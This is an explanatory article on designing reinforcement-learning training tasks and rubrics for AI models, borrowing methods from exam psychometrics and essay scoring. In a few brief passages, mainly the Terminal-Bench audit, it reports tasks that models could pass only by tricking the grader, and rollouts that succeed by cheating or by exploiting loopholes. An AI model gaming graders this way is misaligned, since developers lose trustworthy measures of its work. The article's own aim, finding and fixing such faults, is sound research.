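Human and model results can't substitute for each other. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) compared the discrimination of reading questions, calculated from language models' answers, with the real figures from students and found a rank correlation of only 0.23.

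The right group of models depends on what the author is deciding. To find broken tasks, an author needs models of very different strength, because a wrong answer key shows up when strong models fail a task that weak ones pass. To predict whether a task is at a useful level for training, the author needs the model that will train on it, or a very similar one. If a panel of old, weak models can't do a task, that is little evidence about whether a model released this month can.

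### When there is no single ability

Discrimination is useful only if success on the other tasks is a fair measure of the skill needed for the task being evaluated. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single ability explained only 47% of the differences between models across their eight safety benchmarks, while three abilities explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful, so higher scores on some benchmarks went with lower scores on others. If an evaluator added all the scores together, a good question about unnecessary refusals could have negative discrimination, and the evaluator might delete it.

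The problem is milder for knowledge and reasoning. Paquin and Jain estimated a correlation of 0.965 between models' ability on the science and maths questions in MMLU and their ability on the rest. But a buyer who picked the top 50 models by overall score for work that needs scientific reasoning would still miss about 22% of the models that belonged on the list.

*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) extends IRT to allow for such differences. It places models and questions on a shared map, and a model has a better chance on nearby questions than its overall ability would predict. A task author can get part of the benefit more simply by comparing the spreadsheet task only with other spreadsheet tasks, as with the geometry questions in the previous section. This leaves fewer tasks to compare with, so the total is noisier.

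### What an author can do with a few models

Some checks need no models at all. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, audited tasks from a benchmark in which AI agents work through a computer's command line. No agent had honestly passed 125 of them. Item statistics are useless on such tasks, because when everyone fails there is nothing to correlate. The team instead looked at what happened when the task's own reference solution went through the grader, and whether the agents had failed for reasons unrelated to the task. The 125 tasks fell into five groups:

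| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Reference solution passes, and no other fault found | 78 |
| Reference solution fails | 14 |
| At least half the failures came from faulty infrastructure | 8 |
| Passable only by tricking the grader | 4 |
| Too little evidence to say | 21 |

On one of the tasks with faulty infrastructure, all 18 attempts crashed before the agent could do any real work. Without the audit, its 0% score would have looked the same as that of a very hard task. The audit also included runs with an empty solution, to confirm that the grader rejects it. Both runs are cheap, and an author should do them before paying for any rollouts.

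A passing reference solution is only limited evidence that a task is sound, because an author who misunderstood the task will make the same mistake in both the solution and the grader. Of the 78 tasks with no known fault, 53 had only one recorded run of the reference solution.

Two or three models can expose such a mistake if they fail in the same way. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), researchers had agents rebuild old software from its specifications. Three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that contradicted the reference solution, which had multiplied by a scale factor that the specification never defined. The researchers found 28 faults in their graders, and in all but one case they had first blamed the model. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide for benchmark authors, calls it "usually fishy" when several agents give the same wrong answer.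 A shared wrong answer doesn't always mean the task is faulty, as the GPQA questions show, but comparing the failed answers takes almost no effort.

An author can also choose two models of clearly different strength, such as the largest and smallest in a family, and run each ten times. If the small model passes eight times and the large one twice, the difference is very unlikely to be luck, because two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large in that direction only about 1% of the time. A gap of five passes to four could easily be luck. The twenty rollouts cost about $150 by the earlier estimate. Two models from one family can share a habit, so adding a pair from another developer makes the check much stronger.

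A developer training its own model has checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. Later checkpoints are usually stronger, and the developer can confirm this on other tasks. If the pass rate on one task falls across successive checkpoints while the rate on similar tasks rises, the grader may be rejecting something the model has learned to do properly. Checkpoints trained on the task itself are unsuitable for this comparison because they may have learned its loopholes.

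Authors who build many tasks from one template can also average the tasks' discrimination. With eight models, the discrimination of a single task has a standard error of almost 0.4. If 50 tasks share a template, the error in their average could be as small as 0.05, unless the models share a habit that affects all 50. An average near zero would then be a good reason to suspect the template. To find a single bad task among the 50, somebody would still have to read the rollouts.

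## How hard should a training task be, compared with a test question?

Exam boards and buyers of training tasks both reject questions that are too easy or too hard, but the buyers set both limits much lower. Billings and colleagues are wary of exam questions that more than 95% or fewer than 30% of examinees get right. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed would accept a task that the model passes only 2% or 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 rollouts. One suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the model can start to pass the 0% tasks after some training. At a pass rate of about 70%, a developer might drop the task and move on to harder ones.

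A nursing board that set an exam at these levels would learn almost nothing, because nearly every candidate would score close to zero.

### Why a model needs both passes and failures

The buyers set a minimum because, with this training method, the model learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all fail. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, describes a training run whose reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was far too hard for the model. The remedy was to start with easier tasks, raise the difficulty gradually, and check before training that groups contained both passes and failures.

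Training can fail even when the task is possible. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) used a puzzle about a network in which ten paths, each ten nodes long, lead out from a centre. Every standard training method failed on it, although all of them could learn a version with three paths of three nodes each. Mixing in easier data got the training started.

Successes can be rarer when there are more rollouts. If the pass rate is p, the chance of at least one success in n rollouts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a pass rate of 2%, that is about 73% for 64 rollouts and 92% for 128. The last three columns of the table below give the chance that a group contains at least one pass and one failure.

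| Pass rate (p) | p × (1 − p) | 8 rollouts | 64 rollouts | 128 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 8% | 47% | 72% |
| 2% | 0.020 | 15% | 73% | 92% |
| 5% | 0.048 | 34% | 96% | Over 99% |
| 30% | 0.210 | 94% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 50% | 0.250 | 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 70% | 0.210 | 94% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 95% | 0.048 | 34% | 96% | Over 99% |

A task that the model solves 2% of the time is therefore reasonable for a developer who runs 64 rollouts per task and nearly worthless to one who runs eight. An author who doesn't know how many rollouts the developer will run can't say whether such a task is too hard.

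The second column is the variance of a pass-fail reward. The reward is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its average is p. A pass is 1 − p above the average and a failure is p below it. The variance is the average squared distance, p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). The same expression determines an exam question's information, so the variance is also largest when p is 50%.

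*LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) calls this variance a question's learnability and proves, under some simplifying assumptions, that the expected improvement from one training update can't exceed a quantity proportional to it. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses the same expression and recommends keeping prompts in the middle band of difficulty.

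The proof sets an upper limit on what a model can learn from a question, but the model may learn nothing. Foster and colleagues give the example of asking a model whether a coin someone has just flipped landed on heads. The pass rate would be 50% and the learnability as high as possible, but there is nothing to learn.

### Where the parallel with exams stops

By this measure, a task the model solves 50% of the time is worth about 13 times as much as one it solves 2% of the time. Buyers can still accept the harder task because GRPO, in its usual form, also divides each rollout's score by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

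Suppose one rollout in 64 passes a hard task. The average reward is 1/64, so the pass is 0.98 above average and each failure is 0.016 below. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.124, gives scores of 7.9 and −0.13. On a medium task that 32 of the 64 rollouts pass, every score would be 1 or −1. The squares of the 64 scores add up to 64 for both tasks, so the hard task can change the model about as much as the medium one. Without the division, the sums would be about 1 for the hard task and 16 for the medium one.

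With the division, then, a task's usefulness depends mostly on whether the group is mixed at all, and by that standard a 5% task with 64 rollouts is nearly as good as a 50% task. Foster and colleagues note, however, that several attempts to reproduce R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, worked much better without the division. Learning from rare successes also has a drawback, because nearly all the encouragement goes to a single rollout, which may have passed by luck or by cheating.

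The parallel also fails because training changes a task's difficulty. An exam question that 5% of examinees get right is as informative as one that 95% get right, at least for examinees whose own chances match those figures. But a training task that starts at a 5% pass rate can keep teaching the model as the rate climbs, while one that starts at 95% leaves the model almost no room to improve. This is why the buyers' range, from about 2% to 70%, is so much lower than an exam board's.

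### Choosing tasks by pass rate

Foster and colleagues tested whether choosing questions with high learnability improves training. At each training step, they took four times as many maths questions as they needed, had the model try each one eight times, and trained on the quarter with the highest p(1 − p). They ran five comparisons across three training methods and three sets of questions. In all five, final test accuracy was higher than with ordinary training, by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points. The models also reached the ordinary run's best score in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps.

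The saving in time is smaller because the extra attempts make each training step longer. In one setup, a step took 280 seconds instead of 220, which turns a 2.5-fold saving in steps into roughly a twofold saving in time. The models were also small, with 1 to 1.5 billion weights. The method barely helped a model that had already had a lot of reinforcement learning, although many of its questions still had high learnability.

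Filtering the tasks once, before training, takes less work. *LEGO-RL* (2026) started with 36,884 candidate coding tasks, applied other checks, and then kept only the 2,699 that a model solved one, two or three times in four trials. But four trials give only a rough estimate of difficulty. A task with a true pass rate of 5% has only a 19% chance of being kept, so the filter removes most of the hard tasks that Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted in the mixture.

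A pass rate estimated from little evidence can also make a useless task look ideal. If a developer can't tell whether a new task is trivial or impossible, the best single guess is a pass rate of 50%, which looks ideal, but every group of rollouts will be all passes or all failures. *ThinkPrior* (2026) avoids this by averaging the chance of a mixed group over all the pass rates the task might have, using another model's success rates as a first guess. It wasted fewer rollouts than the alternatives, but the trained models performed about equally well. *BOTS* (2025) instead updates its estimate of each task's pass rate during training.

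Graded scores have a variance too. *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (2025) prefers tasks on which the quality of a model's final answers varies most. If the spreadsheet grader gave separate marks for the sheet name, the totals and the "Weak" labels, the model could learn from a group of attempts in which no table was fully correct. The marks would have to reward things worth learning, since a mark for the sheet name alone would mostly teach the model to name sheets.

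### Why high discrimination is the wrong goal

Most exams exist to tell strong candidates from weak ones, so exam developers want questions with high discrimination. Suppose four strong models pass a task on every rollout and four weak models fail it on every rollout. The task separates the two groups perfectly, but none of the eight models can learn anything from it. A task that all eight pass one time in 20 has no discrimination, but it might be useful for training all of them.

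Item response theory shows the same conflict. If a task's discrimination (a) is 1.5, its pass rate climbs from 2% to 70% over about 3.2 units of ability. If a is 3, the same climb takes about 1.6 units. In an exam, the second task would be four times as informative at its peak, but an improving model would outgrow it after half as much gain in ability.

Discrimination is still a good way to find faulty graders. Beyond that, an author has no reason to prefer a task with a discrimination of 0.6 to one with 0.3.

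Test developers faced a similar problem with tests of whether pupils have learned a particular unit. If the teaching is good, nearly everyone will answer correctly afterwards, and a question that everyone gets right has no discrimination. Popham and Husek argued in 1969 that such a question could still be very good, as Gordon (1976) recounts in *A Comparison of Three Bases for Determining Item Discrimination*.

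### Questions that get easier after teaching

Cox and Vargas proposed a different statistic in 1966. They gave the same question before and after teaching and subtracted:

difference = p after teaching − p before teaching

If 10% of pupils answer a question correctly before the lessons and 97% do afterwards, the difference is 0.87. An exam board would find the question too hard before the lessons and too easy after them, but the gain is strong evidence that the pupils learned something. If the share rises only from 60% to 62%, either the question tests something the lessons didn't cover or the lessons didn't work.

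Researchers now call this property instructional sensitivity. It has received much less attention than discrimination. Polikoff concluded in *Instructional Sensitivity as a Psychometric Property of Assessments* that test developers, states and researchers rarely, if ever, investigate it.

Choosing questions by one statistic often gives a different set from choosing by the other. Gordon describes a study of 59 statistics questions, with just 28 students, in which the correlation between the two was only 0.47, although they would have led to the same decision on 71% of the questions. In Gordon's own data, the two were significantly related for 240 true/false questions but not for 60 multiple-choice ones. Gordon also reviews a study by Crehan, which found that choosing questions by their before-and-after difference was one of two methods that produced the most valid tests, though the tests were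 no more reliable.

Questions can differ greatly in how much easier they become after teaching. *Modeling instructional sensitivity using a longitudinal multilevel differential item functioning approach* (Naumann, Hochweber and Hartig, 2014) analysed answers from 916 German third-graders who had four and a half lessons on why things float or sink. Its model implies that an average pupil's chance of answering correctly rose from about 7% to 79% on one question and from about 28% to 50% on another. All nine measures in the test became easier, but six did so by noticeably different amounts in different classes, so a single figure for the whole group hides that variation.

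They also analysed a German study of ninth-graders' language awareness. Its questions were less closely tied to particular lessons, and most changed much less in difficulty over the school year, though one became harder.

A before-and-after difference can't separate the effect of teaching from that of growing older unless some pupils go without the lessons. The pupils in the floating and sinking study also saw the same questions twice, about three weeks apart. In *A latent trait look at pretest-posttest validation of criterion-referenced test items*, van der Linden (1981) objects that the difference depends on which pupils take the test, and that choosing questions by it pointlessly maximises scores after teaching. He proposed instead judging a question by how much information it gives about pupils near the passing score.

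### Measuring the difference on a model

For training tasks, the before-and-after difference is a much better measure, because training is meant to change the model. *Beyond Solvability* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) measures something very close to it. The method briefly trains a copy of the model on about 3% of the tasks, then compares how often the original and the trained copy solve each task in the whole collection. It gives priority to tasks whose pass rate rose and still has room to rise.

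They then tested whether this gives any information beyond the pass rate. They sorted maths tasks into three bands by starting pass rate, then split each band into two halves, one with large gains and one with small gains, with the same average starting rate. They trained a small model on each half.

| Average starting pass rate | Best test accuracy, small-gain tasks | Best test accuracy, large-gain tasks |
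|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 33.8% | 43.4% |
| 17% | 36.1% | 39.1% |
| 68% | 38.7% | 39.8% |

The best of the six sets consisted of tasks that the model had almost never solved at the start, which supports the interviewee who wanted some 0% tasks in the mixture. However, the 43.4% was a peak, and the gap in that band averaged less than two points over the whole run. The results come from two runs of each experiment on models with no more than 4 billion weights, and all the tasks had pass-fail rewards.

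An author could measure the sensitivity of the spreadsheet task in much the same way. Models also solve the problem of the missing control group, since a developer can make identical copies of one model and train them differently. Suppose each copy below attempts the task 64 times, without having trained on the task itself. (The numbers are invented.)

| Copy of the model | Passes out of 64 |
|---|---|
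| Before any further training | 3 |
| Trained on chemistry tasks | 5 |
| Trained for as long on other spreadsheet tasks | 15 |

The spreadsheet training accounts for the difference between 15 and 5 passes, about 16 percentage points. With so few rollouts, the true figure could be from 3 to 28 points. The 192 rollouts would cost $1,440 by the earlier estimate, which is too much for one task. But the trained copies can attempt every other task in the collection, so the cost of training them is spread across the whole collection.

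This experiment shows that spreadsheet training helps with the task, but it doesn't directly test whether the task is good spreadsheet training. To test that, a developer would train a model on the task and check whether it improves on new spreadsheet tasks. The effect of a single task is far too small to detect, so Zhou and colleagues trained on groups of tasks.

### When every rollout fails

A pass rate of zero can mean that the task is too hard for the model, that it is broken, or that the model was unlucky. A task with a true pass rate of 31% will produce eight failures in a row about one time in 20. Sixty-four failures in a row are about as likely at a true pass rate of 4.6%, so they are much better evidence that the model can't do the task.

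When a model fails a task, more rollouts won't show whether anyone else can solve it. A blind solve tests that. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often tasks that a model fails are faulty. It audited SWE-Gym, a collection of code repair tasks taken from real software projects, by having models from two companies look for tests that might reject a correct repair. A suspected fault counted only if a model then wrote a reasonable repair and the tests rejected it.

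In a sample of 512 tasks, the model failed 77 on all eight attempts. Of those 77, 74% had a test that rejected correct repairs, compared with 20% of the tasks that the model sometimes solved.

Models decided which repairs were reasonable, so the figures depend on their judgement. Two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspect test conditions without knowing the verdicts, and agreed that the requirement was missing from the task in 33 of them, including all eight conditions from never-solved tasks. The repairs themselves provide better evidence. When Zhang and colleagues added the missing requirement to the description, the model solved the repaired tasks about two more times in eight, on average. One task went from zero passes to seven after a single added sentence.

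SWE-Gym had already confirmed that each task's reference solution passed its tests, but that check missed all of these faults. Some of the 78 unsolved Terminal-Bench tasks in which Lue Chee Lip and colleagues found no fault may therefore still be faulty. The share of bad tasks is probably lower there than in SWE-Gym, because people wrote the Terminal-Bench tasks specifically for the benchmark and reviewers discussed them.

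Zhang and colleagues found that deleting every task with a pass rate of zero produced no average gain across two coding benchmarks. They trained a model on the original sample, on that sample without the never-solved tasks, and on an audited set of the same size and similar difficulty to the original. Training on the audited set produced scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on the two benchmarks than training on the original sample.

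A faulty task changes the model mainly when the model sometimes solves it, because training then rewards the repairs that happen to match a requirement nobody stated. A faulty task that the model never solves wastes computing power but almost never changes the model. Faulty tasks that were sometimes solved supplied about a fifth of the mixed groups (those with both passing and failing attempts), whether or not the never-solved tasks were removed. A pass rate of 30% is therefore no evidence that the grader is right, and such a task's author has as much reason to check the grader as if the model had never solved the task.

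Deleting every task with a zero pass rate also throws away good tasks. During training, the model began to earn rewards on previously unsolved tasks that had passed the audit, while those with faulty tests stayed unsolved. A developer who finds a task with a zero pass rate should first run the reference solution, then get a blind solve, and then read a few failed rollouts to see whether they all fail on the same unstated detail. If the task passes these checks, the developer can keep it alongside easier tasks of the same kind and measure its pass rate again after some training.

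## What can the scoring of essays teach about rubrics for AI training?

Like task authors who write rubrics, exam boards often have to score work that has no single right answer. They call essays and other answers that examinees produce "constructed responses". Experts disagree a great deal when grading them. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026) describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. On a scale where 1 means perfectly consistent, the average of all 17 grades had a reliability of 0.96, but a single professor's grades reached only 0.58. In a German mock exam, 15 or 16 markers graded each of 15 scripts on an 18-point scale. The highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.5 points apart on average.

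Exam boards can't pay 17 professors to read each essay, so they get usable scores from one or two scorers by controlling how those scorers work.

### How ETS scores an essay

Baldwin, Fowles and Livingston (2005), in *Guidelines for Constructed-Response and Other Performance Assessments*, set out the procedure for ETS. McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues (2021), in *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring*, add two case studies with numbers. Together they give these steps:

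1. Developers write the task and its rubric together, so that scorers never reward something the directions didn't ask for.
2. They try both on people like the future examinees, revise the rubric, and try it again. A three-point scale may become a four-point one if the responses vary more than anyone expected.
3. Experts agree on scores for a set of real responses. Some of these, called benchmarks, show new scorers a clear example of each score. Others, called rangefinders, usually come without their scores, so that scorers can practise.
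4. Scorers train on the task and take a qualifying test. On a six-point scale, a trainee might have to match the agreed score on at least 25 of 50 responses and be more than one point off on no more than two.
5. Scoring leaders plant responses with agreed scores among the real ones, without telling the scorers which they are. One case study plants every 20th response. The other plants every tenth, because its scorers work only occasionally.
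6. A second person scores a random share of the responses, 5% in one case study. If a single essay decides the result, at least two people score every response.
7. When two scores differ by more than a set amount, another person scores the response. One case study then averages all three scores.

Even subject experts need the training in step 4. ETS (2010) warns that "content knowledge alone is not sufficient", because scorers must learn the procedure for the particular question. Scorers of the Massachusetts state tests begin by answering the question themselves, according to the state's Department of Elementary and Secondary Education.

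ETS also checks whether scoring standards change from year to year. In one case study, scorers receive 2,000 old responses mixed in with the new ones. If the average score at any level has shifted by more than a quarter of a point, staff look for the cause.

### Exact agreement and weighted kappa

The qualifying test in step 4 allows half of a trainee's scores to be wrong, but hardly any to be badly wrong. Only some of the usual statistics for scorers distinguish small errors from large ones.

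Exact agreement is the share of responses that get the same score from two scorers. Cohen's kappa adjusts this for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Quadratic weighted kappa also counts how far apart the scores are. It squares each difference, so a two-point disagreement costs four times as much as a one-point disagreement:

weighted kappa = 1 − (sum of squared differences ÷ the sum expected by chance)

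In an invented example, two pairs of scorers each score 20 paragraphs from 1 to 3. Each scorer gives six 1s, eight 2s and six 3s, so for both pairs, chance agreement is 34% and the expected sum of squared differences between their scores by chance is 24.

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 14 | 14 |
| One point apart | 6 | 0 |
| Two points apart | 0 | 6 |
| Exact agreement | 70% | 70% |
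| Kappa | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.75 | 0 |

The second pair agree on every middling paragraph, but on the other 12 they are as likely to give opposite verdicts as the same one, which only the weighted kappa shows.

In one ETS case study, weighted kappa was historically 0.73 to 0.83 between two scorers and 0.78 to 0.85 between scorers and the agreed scores. Exact agreement tends to be higher when there are fewer possible scores, so scorers in the ETS case studies are expected to match the agreed score on at least 80% of attempts when there are two possible scores, 70% when there are three, and 60% when there are five. A developer's report that a judging model "agrees 75% of the time" is therefore hard to interpret without the number of possible scores.

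### One overall score or a list of criteria

In holistic scoring, the scorer gives the whole response one score, usually on a scale of four to ten levels. In analytic scoring, the scorer checks a list of separate features, typically with a yes or no for each. Core scoring combines the two. A response must have certain essential features to reach a critical score, and other features then earn extra points.

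In Nagl's survey of the evidence, rubrics raise agreement among human scorers, especially when they are analytic, written for the particular task, and supported by sample responses or training. But shared criteria alone didn't make the marking of law essays consistent. Nagl also cites a study in which attorneys ranked answers written at three levels of quality. Comparing the answers in pairs recovered the order of quality better than rubric scores did.

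Authors who write rubrics as lists may also be tempted to reward whatever is easiest to count. Baldwin and colleagues discuss an essay about an environmental issue. A rubric that required a certain number of examples for the top score would be easy to apply, but the test would then measure how many examples people can produce, not how well they think and write.

### How AI developers turn a rubric into a reward

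*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes two methods that closely match analytic and holistic scoring. Both use a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt. In the analytic version, a judging model decides whether the rollout meets each criterion, and the reward is the points earned divided by the points available. In the holistic version, the judge reads the whole list and gives a single score.

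Suppose the rubric for the spreadsheet task gives five points for correct totals, three for correct "Weak" labels and two for a good explanatory paragraph. A rollout that gets only the totals right earns 0.5, and so does one with wrong totals, correct labels and a good paragraph.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues for judging one criterion at a time. When a judge compares two rollouts on ten equally weighted criteria at once, a difference on any one criterion counts for only a tenth of its size, and differences on the other nine can hide it. This analysis is informal, but human scoring has a similar problem, the halo effect, in which a scorer's opinion of one part of the work affects their scoring of the rest. ETS reduces it by giving different parts to different scorers.

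*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows what careful rubric writing involves. People wrote all 2,593 criteria for the benchmark's 101 research questions, with 20 to 43 criteria per question. One expert drafted each question and its rubric, a second sent them back with comments until both were satisfied, and a third made the final changes. The project took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 per question. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier for the spreadsheet task, that is about $2,800 per question, above the usual top price of $2,000 for a training task.

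*ResearchRubrics* gives each criterion a weight from −5 to 5, with negative weights penalising mistakes. A weight of 4 or 5, positive or negative, marks a criterion as mandatory, much like the essential features in core scoring. However, if the reward is the sum of the points, a rollout can miss a mandatory four-point criterion and make up the loss with two optional two-point ones, which core scoring wouldn't allow.

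### Do judging models agree with experts?

How well language models agree with human experts depends on what they are judging. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found that the majority verdict of three language models matched human experts' preferences 69.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.30. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 56% agreement. Agreement was 78% to 84% on which answer better addressed the requirements, but only 50% to 66% on which had the clearer plan for carrying out the work.

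The models were also stricter than the experts. When a human failed an answer on a criterion, each model agreed 89% to 98% of the time, but the models also failed answers that humans had passed. A strict judge does less harm in training than in an exam, because training compares rollouts of the same task, and marking them all down equally doesn't change the comparison. Strictness does harm when every rollout fails a criterion, because that criterion then has no influence on the reward.

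Scorers agree less when they can give partial credit. *ResearchRubrics* reports agreement between judging models and people of 0.72 to 0.76 with yes/no verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 when judges could also award half marks, where 1 is perfect agreement. Part of the drop is arithmetic, because two scorers have more ways to differ with three categories than with two.

The numbers on a scale also affect the scores that judging models give. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of the score levels without changing their descriptions, then converted the scores back. A judge that relied only on the descriptions would give the same scores, apart from its ordinary variation between runs. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, the reversal affected every judge to some degree. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had 12 people and six models score on three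 scales, and found that the models agreed most closely with the people on a scale of 0 to 5. An author who switches from a five-point scale to a ten-point one should therefore check the judge again.

Some of this disagreement comes from the experts. Nagl notes that studies of automatic legal graders rarely report how far the human graders agreed with one another. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether a kappa of 0.30 reflects a poor automatic grader or a question on which experts differ.

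### Does better wording help?

Replacing vague criteria with specific ones can help human scorers agree. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes a rubric that awarded three points for a "thorough and accurate explanation" with at least two details that "clearly support the argument". In the revised version, an answer needed the required concept and two supporting details. Changes like this raised agreement between scorers by up to 30%, probably because scorers no longer had to decide what counted as thorough.

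For judging models the results are less consistent. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and a Llama model score school essays on separate criteria such as ideas and organisation. They measured agreement with human scorers by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two scorers rank all the essays in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. For one set of essays, they compared a prompt that asked about each criterion separately with one that also added context and three sample essays (strong, middling and weak) to the rubric. With the additions, GPT-4o's agreement rose by between 0.05 and 0.11, while the Llama model's stayed the same or fell by up to 0.04. Both are old models, but the difference between them suggests that an edit that helps one judge may not help another.

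Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether unclear criteria can be found by looking at where judging models disagree. They split existing rubrics into 75 small criteria and had five models from three companies apply them to news summaries, medical conversations and chatbot dialogue. An editing model then rewrote the 23 criteria the models disagreed on most and, for comparison, 23 chosen at random from the rest.

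On the summaries, the rewriting raised the judges' agreement with one another by 0.069 from 0.577, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it brought their ratings no closer to the experts'. Rewriting the random criteria barely changed the judges' agreement with one another. On the other two sets of material, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the standard Han and Kim had set in advance.

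The likely reason is that the editor had no information about what the experts meant. If "coherent" has two possible meanings, an editor can end the dispute by choosing either, but half the time it may choose the one the experts didn't mean. An exam board avoids this by having experts agree on scores for real responses before it words the rubric to match.

### From a vague criterion to a scorable one

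Suppose the spreadsheet prompt also asks for a short paragraph telling a manager which regions are weak and how far their revenue fell. In the workbook, only North is weak. Its revenue after refunds fell from $105,000 to $84,000. The author's first attempt at a criterion is:

> The paragraph clearly explains the results.

Two careful scorers could disagree about almost any paragraph, since "clearly" has no threshold and "the results" might mean one region or all of them. The author tries again:

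> The paragraph says that North's revenue fell by 20%.

The author then tests this version on three rollouts:

| Paragraph | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "North is the only weak region. Its revenue fell 20%, from $105,000 to $84,000." | Pass |
| "North is the weak one. It took about $21,000 less than last year." | Borderline |
| "Results were mixed, and North faces challenges that deserve attention." | Fail |

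The third paragraph reads smoothly and might have passed the first version of the criterion, but a manager would learn very little from it. The second fails the new criterion as written, although it answers the question, because the prompt never asked for a percentage. The criterion is therefore at fault, and the author changes it:

> The paragraph says how far North's revenue fell. Accept 20%, $21,000 or both yearly totals, and accept rounding such as "about a fifth".

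The three paragraphs stay with the criterion as sample responses. The borderline one is the most useful, because few scorers would need help with the other two. A separate criterion should check that the paragraph calls no other region weak, because when one criterion contains two requirements, scorers have to guess how to score a response that meets only one.

The author also has to decide how to score a figure that is wrong because of an earlier error. Suppose the model forgot the refunds, so its table shows North falling by 12%, and the paragraph accurately reports 12%. The rollout has already lost the points for the totals. Deducting points for the 12% as well would count the same error twice, and Nagl explains that German exam law forbids this. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) deals with the opposite problem, in which criteria depend on one another but the reward adds them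 up as if they were independent. A rollout that labels the wrong region weak could then still earn points for stating how far that region fell. For this task, the author could reasonably accept a figure that matches the model's own table, provided that the paragraph is about North. The model would then lose points only for the wrong totals.

### Treating each criterion as a test question

Test developers calculate the difficulty and discrimination of each question, and a rubric author can do the same for each criterion. Unlike with pass-fail tasks, rollouts from a single model are enough, because each rollout is graded on every criterion and the author can compare its result on one criterion with its score on the others.

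Suppose the author runs 64 rollouts of the spreadsheet task. (The numbers are invented.)

| Criterion | Pass rate | Correlation with the other criteria | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals subtract refunds | 45% | 0.48 | Keep |
| Paragraph says how far North fell | 60% | 0.35 | Keep |
| Paragraph uses full sentences | 100% | None | Drop, or keep only as a safeguard |
| Paragraph gives the reason for the fall | 0% | None | Check whether the workbook contains the reason |
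| Paragraph opens with a summary | 50% | −0.30 | Read the rollouts that failed it |

The criteria with pass rates of 100% and 0% can't affect training until the model changes. The negative correlation is probably too large to be luck. Perhaps the better rollouts open with North's figures and the judge doesn't accept that as a summary.

A criterion that correlates poorly with the rest isn't always faulty, just as good geometry questions look weak on a test made up mostly of algebra. If eight criteria concern arithmetic and one concerns tone, the tone criterion will correlate poorly with the others, even if the manager cares about it most.

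*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the text of a criterion, without the response, predicts the judge's verdict better than chance. This could be because some criteria are easier to meet than others. Anyone can guess, for example, that more responses will use full sentences than will explain why revenue fell. The finding therefore doesn't necessarily mean that judges ignore the responses they grade.

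Researchers now use these statistics during training, in ways that partly conflict. *RuACT* (2026) describes a method, based on the earlier POW3R, that gives a criterion more weight the more evenly the current rollouts split between passing and failing it. It multiplies the weight by 1 + 2p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, so a criterion that half the rollouts pass gets 1.5 times its original weight. ETS does nearly the reverse with the parts of an exam. Baldwin and colleagues describe dividing each part's intended weight by the standard deviation of its scores, because the part on which scores vary most would otherwise dominate the total. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) is closer to ETS. It notes that on some criteria a response with one mistake and a response with ten can both score above 0.9, and it adjusts for differences in spread between criteria before adding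 the scores.

The conflict comes from different aims. An exam board wants the total to reflect what its experts consider important, while a developer who follows POW3R wants a strong signal from the current rollouts. An author who gave the refunds five points because they matter most might be surprised when the training software changes the weights.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) sets the reward to the level of quality that best explains a rollout's whole pattern of passes and failures, instead of adding up the criteria. This is much as an adaptive exam estimates a nurse's ability. A small network estimates each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from its text and keeps adjusting the estimates during training. The method assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality, which the tone example would violate.

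### Training on rubric scores

Yazdani and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion weights on medical, science and general rubrics, with eight rollouts per prompt. Their method raised the share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points compared with adding up the points, and by 2.8 to 5.6 points on the hard criteria in medicine and science. When they judged only half of the criteria, chosen for how informative they would be, the result was within 0.1 points of ordinary training with all of them. They ran each version only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

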